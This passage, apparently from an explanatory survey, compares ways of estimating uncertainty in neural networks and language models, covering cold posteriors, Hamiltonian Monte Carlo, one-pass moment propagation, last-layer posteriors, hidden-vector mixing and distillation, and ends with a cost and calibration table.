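On artificially corrupted photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than every other method tested, and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network did better. This weakens the argument that better approximations of the posterior would make a model's confidence reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

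Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles were about as close to those of Hamiltonian sampling as the predictions of Langevin sampling were, and closer than those of standard variational inference. Seligmann and colleagues used the same Hamiltonian draws as a reference. They found that, on corrupted images, a single IVON or SWAG posterior came closer to the reference than an ensemble of point estimates did, and ensembles of IVON posteriors came closest. The reference is open to doubt, and they cite criticism that the predictions of different chains agree too little. On the film reviews, at least, 98% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains.

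### Cold posteriors

The cold posteriors mentioned earlier sharpen the whole posterior:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [ p(D | θ) · p(θ) ]^(1/T), with T below 1

For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T, so at T = 0.01 every standard deviation is a tenth as large. Temperature scaling uses a different T, which divides the model's scores and flattens its predictions when it is above 1. A cold posterior brings the draws closer together and usually makes their average more confident.

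In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues tested an image classifier and the film-review network that Izmailov and colleagues later used. They reported that the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single ordinary network, and that lower temperatures helped a great deal. T = 1 should be the best choice on average if the prior and the model are right, and they suspected that the usual Gaussian priors were inadequate.

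Izmailov and colleagues disagree. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on the film reviews, although colder posteriors had slightly better ECE. They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and traced the effect to data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of each image, because the effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so a narrower posterior is reasonable.

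Augmentation is less likely to explain the original result on film reviews. The sampler may have caused it, since long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs of the same network did not show the effect.

Cold posteriors may still help with the approximations that language models use. Cheng and colleagues found them helpful with independent Gaussians, which can spread predictions too widely on familiar inputs, as the earlier linear example showed. For these models, a cold posterior is more likely to be correcting a poor approximation than to be evidence against Bayes' rule.

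### Getting the average in one pass

One way to avoid repeated passes is to send means and variances through the network instead of single numbers. In the earlier example, weights with means 0.5 and −0.2 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2 gave an output with mean 0.1 and variance 0.17. If an input also has variance v, it adds v(μ² + σ²) to the output variance, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its weight. With v = 0.04 for both inputs, the output variance rises to 0.184. The next layer receives this mean and variance and repeats the calculation.

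At the end, each score has a mean and a variance. For two options, a standard approximation turns them into an averaged probability:

p̄ ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−m/κ)), with κ = √(1 + πv/8)

In the running example, two settings of the weights give a word scores of 2.20 and 0. The mean is 1.10 and the variance is 1.21, which gives a κ of 1.21. Dividing the mean score by κ gives a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.70 from averaging the two settings' probabilities and 0.75 from using the mean weights alone. κ works like a temperature, but it is larger for inputs whose scores vary more across settings of the weights, while ordinary temperature scaling uses one value for every input.

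Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) built such a system for small ARM processors and found it up to 3,900 times as fast as sampling. Part of the speedup presumably comes from their custom code, since avoiding repeated draws could explain all of it only if the baseline had used thousands of draws. The uncertainty estimates were about as good as with sampling, but Klein and colleagues tested only image networks. The formula above treats a layer's inputs as independent, although they depend on the same earlier weights. Attention in a Transformer also multiplies uncertain values together, so it would need new formulas.

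Randomness in the last layer is easier to apply to language models. Drawing an 8-billion-parameter model's output matrix eight times takes about 1.5 times as much computation as one prediction, as calculated earlier. The DistilBERT results show that last-layer randomness can improve accuracy without improving calibration.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, leave the weights fixed and mix the hidden vectors instead. At each word, they average the outputs of the last few layers in random proportions and pass the mixture through the ordinary output matrix. They can repeat this many times for a word without rerunning the lower layers. They applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model that infers people's intentions from videos, product images and text, and report that it detects wrong answers well from a single generated response.

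The researchers chose the distribution that determines the spread of the mixtures, so this is not a posterior. They call the result epistemic uncertainty, but its calculation starts from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also includes ordinary variety in wording. Another network, trained on correct and incorrect answers, combines the word-by-word values into a score for the whole response, and a separate calibrator converts that score into an error probability. The calibration therefore comes from labelled examples, as in temperature scaling.

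Distillation moves the extra computation into training. It runs many draws of the weights, or an ensemble, on a large set of texts, stores the averaged probabilities p̄, and trains a single student network to reproduce them by minimising −Σ p̄(y) log p_student(y). The student needs one pass per prediction and can keep the calibration of the average, at least on texts like those used to train it.

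Draws that disagree can have the same average as draws that agree, as in the two-setting example. A student trained only on the average therefore cannot reproduce the disagreement. It would need a second output trained to predict it. Sommer and Rügamer's proposal to compress many samples into a smaller set keeps some of the disagreement, but prediction then takes several passes again.

The table compares these methods with the adapter posteriors. Training compute is relative to one ordinary run, M is the number of separately trained networks, and K is the number of draws.

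| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Effect on ECE | Measures epistemic uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1×, plus fitting one number | 1 pass | Can remove average overconfidence on familiar inputs | No |
| Deep ensemble | M× | M passes | Similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on film reviews; almost no gain with DistilBERT | Yes, where members differ |
| LoRA ensemble | M× (adapters only) | M passes | Usually lower, but still 40% in the worst case | Yes, for the adapter |
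| Adapter posterior, mean weights | 1.01–1.23× | 1 pass | From slightly worse to about a quarter lower | No |
| Adapter posterior, K draws | 1.01–1.23× | K passes, usually 4–10 | Often halved or better for 7-billion-parameter models | Yes, for the adapter |
| Short parallel chains | Point estimate, plus one run per chain | 1 pass per chain | Not established for text; lower NLL than an ensemble | Yes, but depends on s |
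| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Tens of millions of epochs | Up to 1,200 passes | About the same as an ensemble | Yes |
| Last-layer posterior | About 1× | About 1.5× for 8 draws | None with DistilBERT | Only for the last layer |
| Means and variances | Posterior training, plus fine-tuning | 1 more complex pass | Shown on image networks only | Approximately |
| Mixed hidden vectors | 1×, plus a separate estimator | 1 pass, plus extra output steps | Depends on a calibrator fitted to labelled answers | Not separately |
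| Distilled average | Posterior or ensemble, plus a student | 1 pass | At best close to that of the average | Only with an extra output |
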